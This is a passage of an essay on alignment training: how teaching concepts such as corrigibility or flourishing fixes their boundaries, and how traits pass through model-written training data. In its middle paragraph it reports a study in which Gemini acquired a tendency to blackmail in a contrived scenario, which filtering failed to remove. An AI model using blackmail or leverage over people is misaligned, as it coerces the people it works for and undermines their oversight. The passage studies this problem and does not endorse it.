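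People can teach a model several concepts, such as low impact, corrigibility and flourishing, and decide afterwards which one its search should pursue. This lets them study how the model uses each concept before they commit to one. But the lessons still settle where each concept ends. Suppose the teachers of "flourishing" review 1,000 short biographies and agree on how to label 950 of them. The other 50 include a life of contented sedation and a monk's life of chosen hardship. If the teachers label these, they decide part of what the AI will pursue if flourishing becomes its goal. If they leave them out, the model will extend the concept in its own way, and may later split it along a line that nobody considered.

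AI models now write much of this training material, and they pass on more than the people training the new model intend. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini picks up when it trains on example answers, including a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Filtering out bad examples often works surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, leaving the prompts out didn't remove the blackmail, but keeping them and having a different model write the answers did. The trait seems to have come from the model that wrote the answers, and nobody yet knows which features of the answers carried it.

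Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the final corrections for the most successful examples in *Teaching Claude Why*. Someone who asks Claude to write lessons on low impact will therefore get Claude's version of low impact, including its answers to cases they never thought to check.
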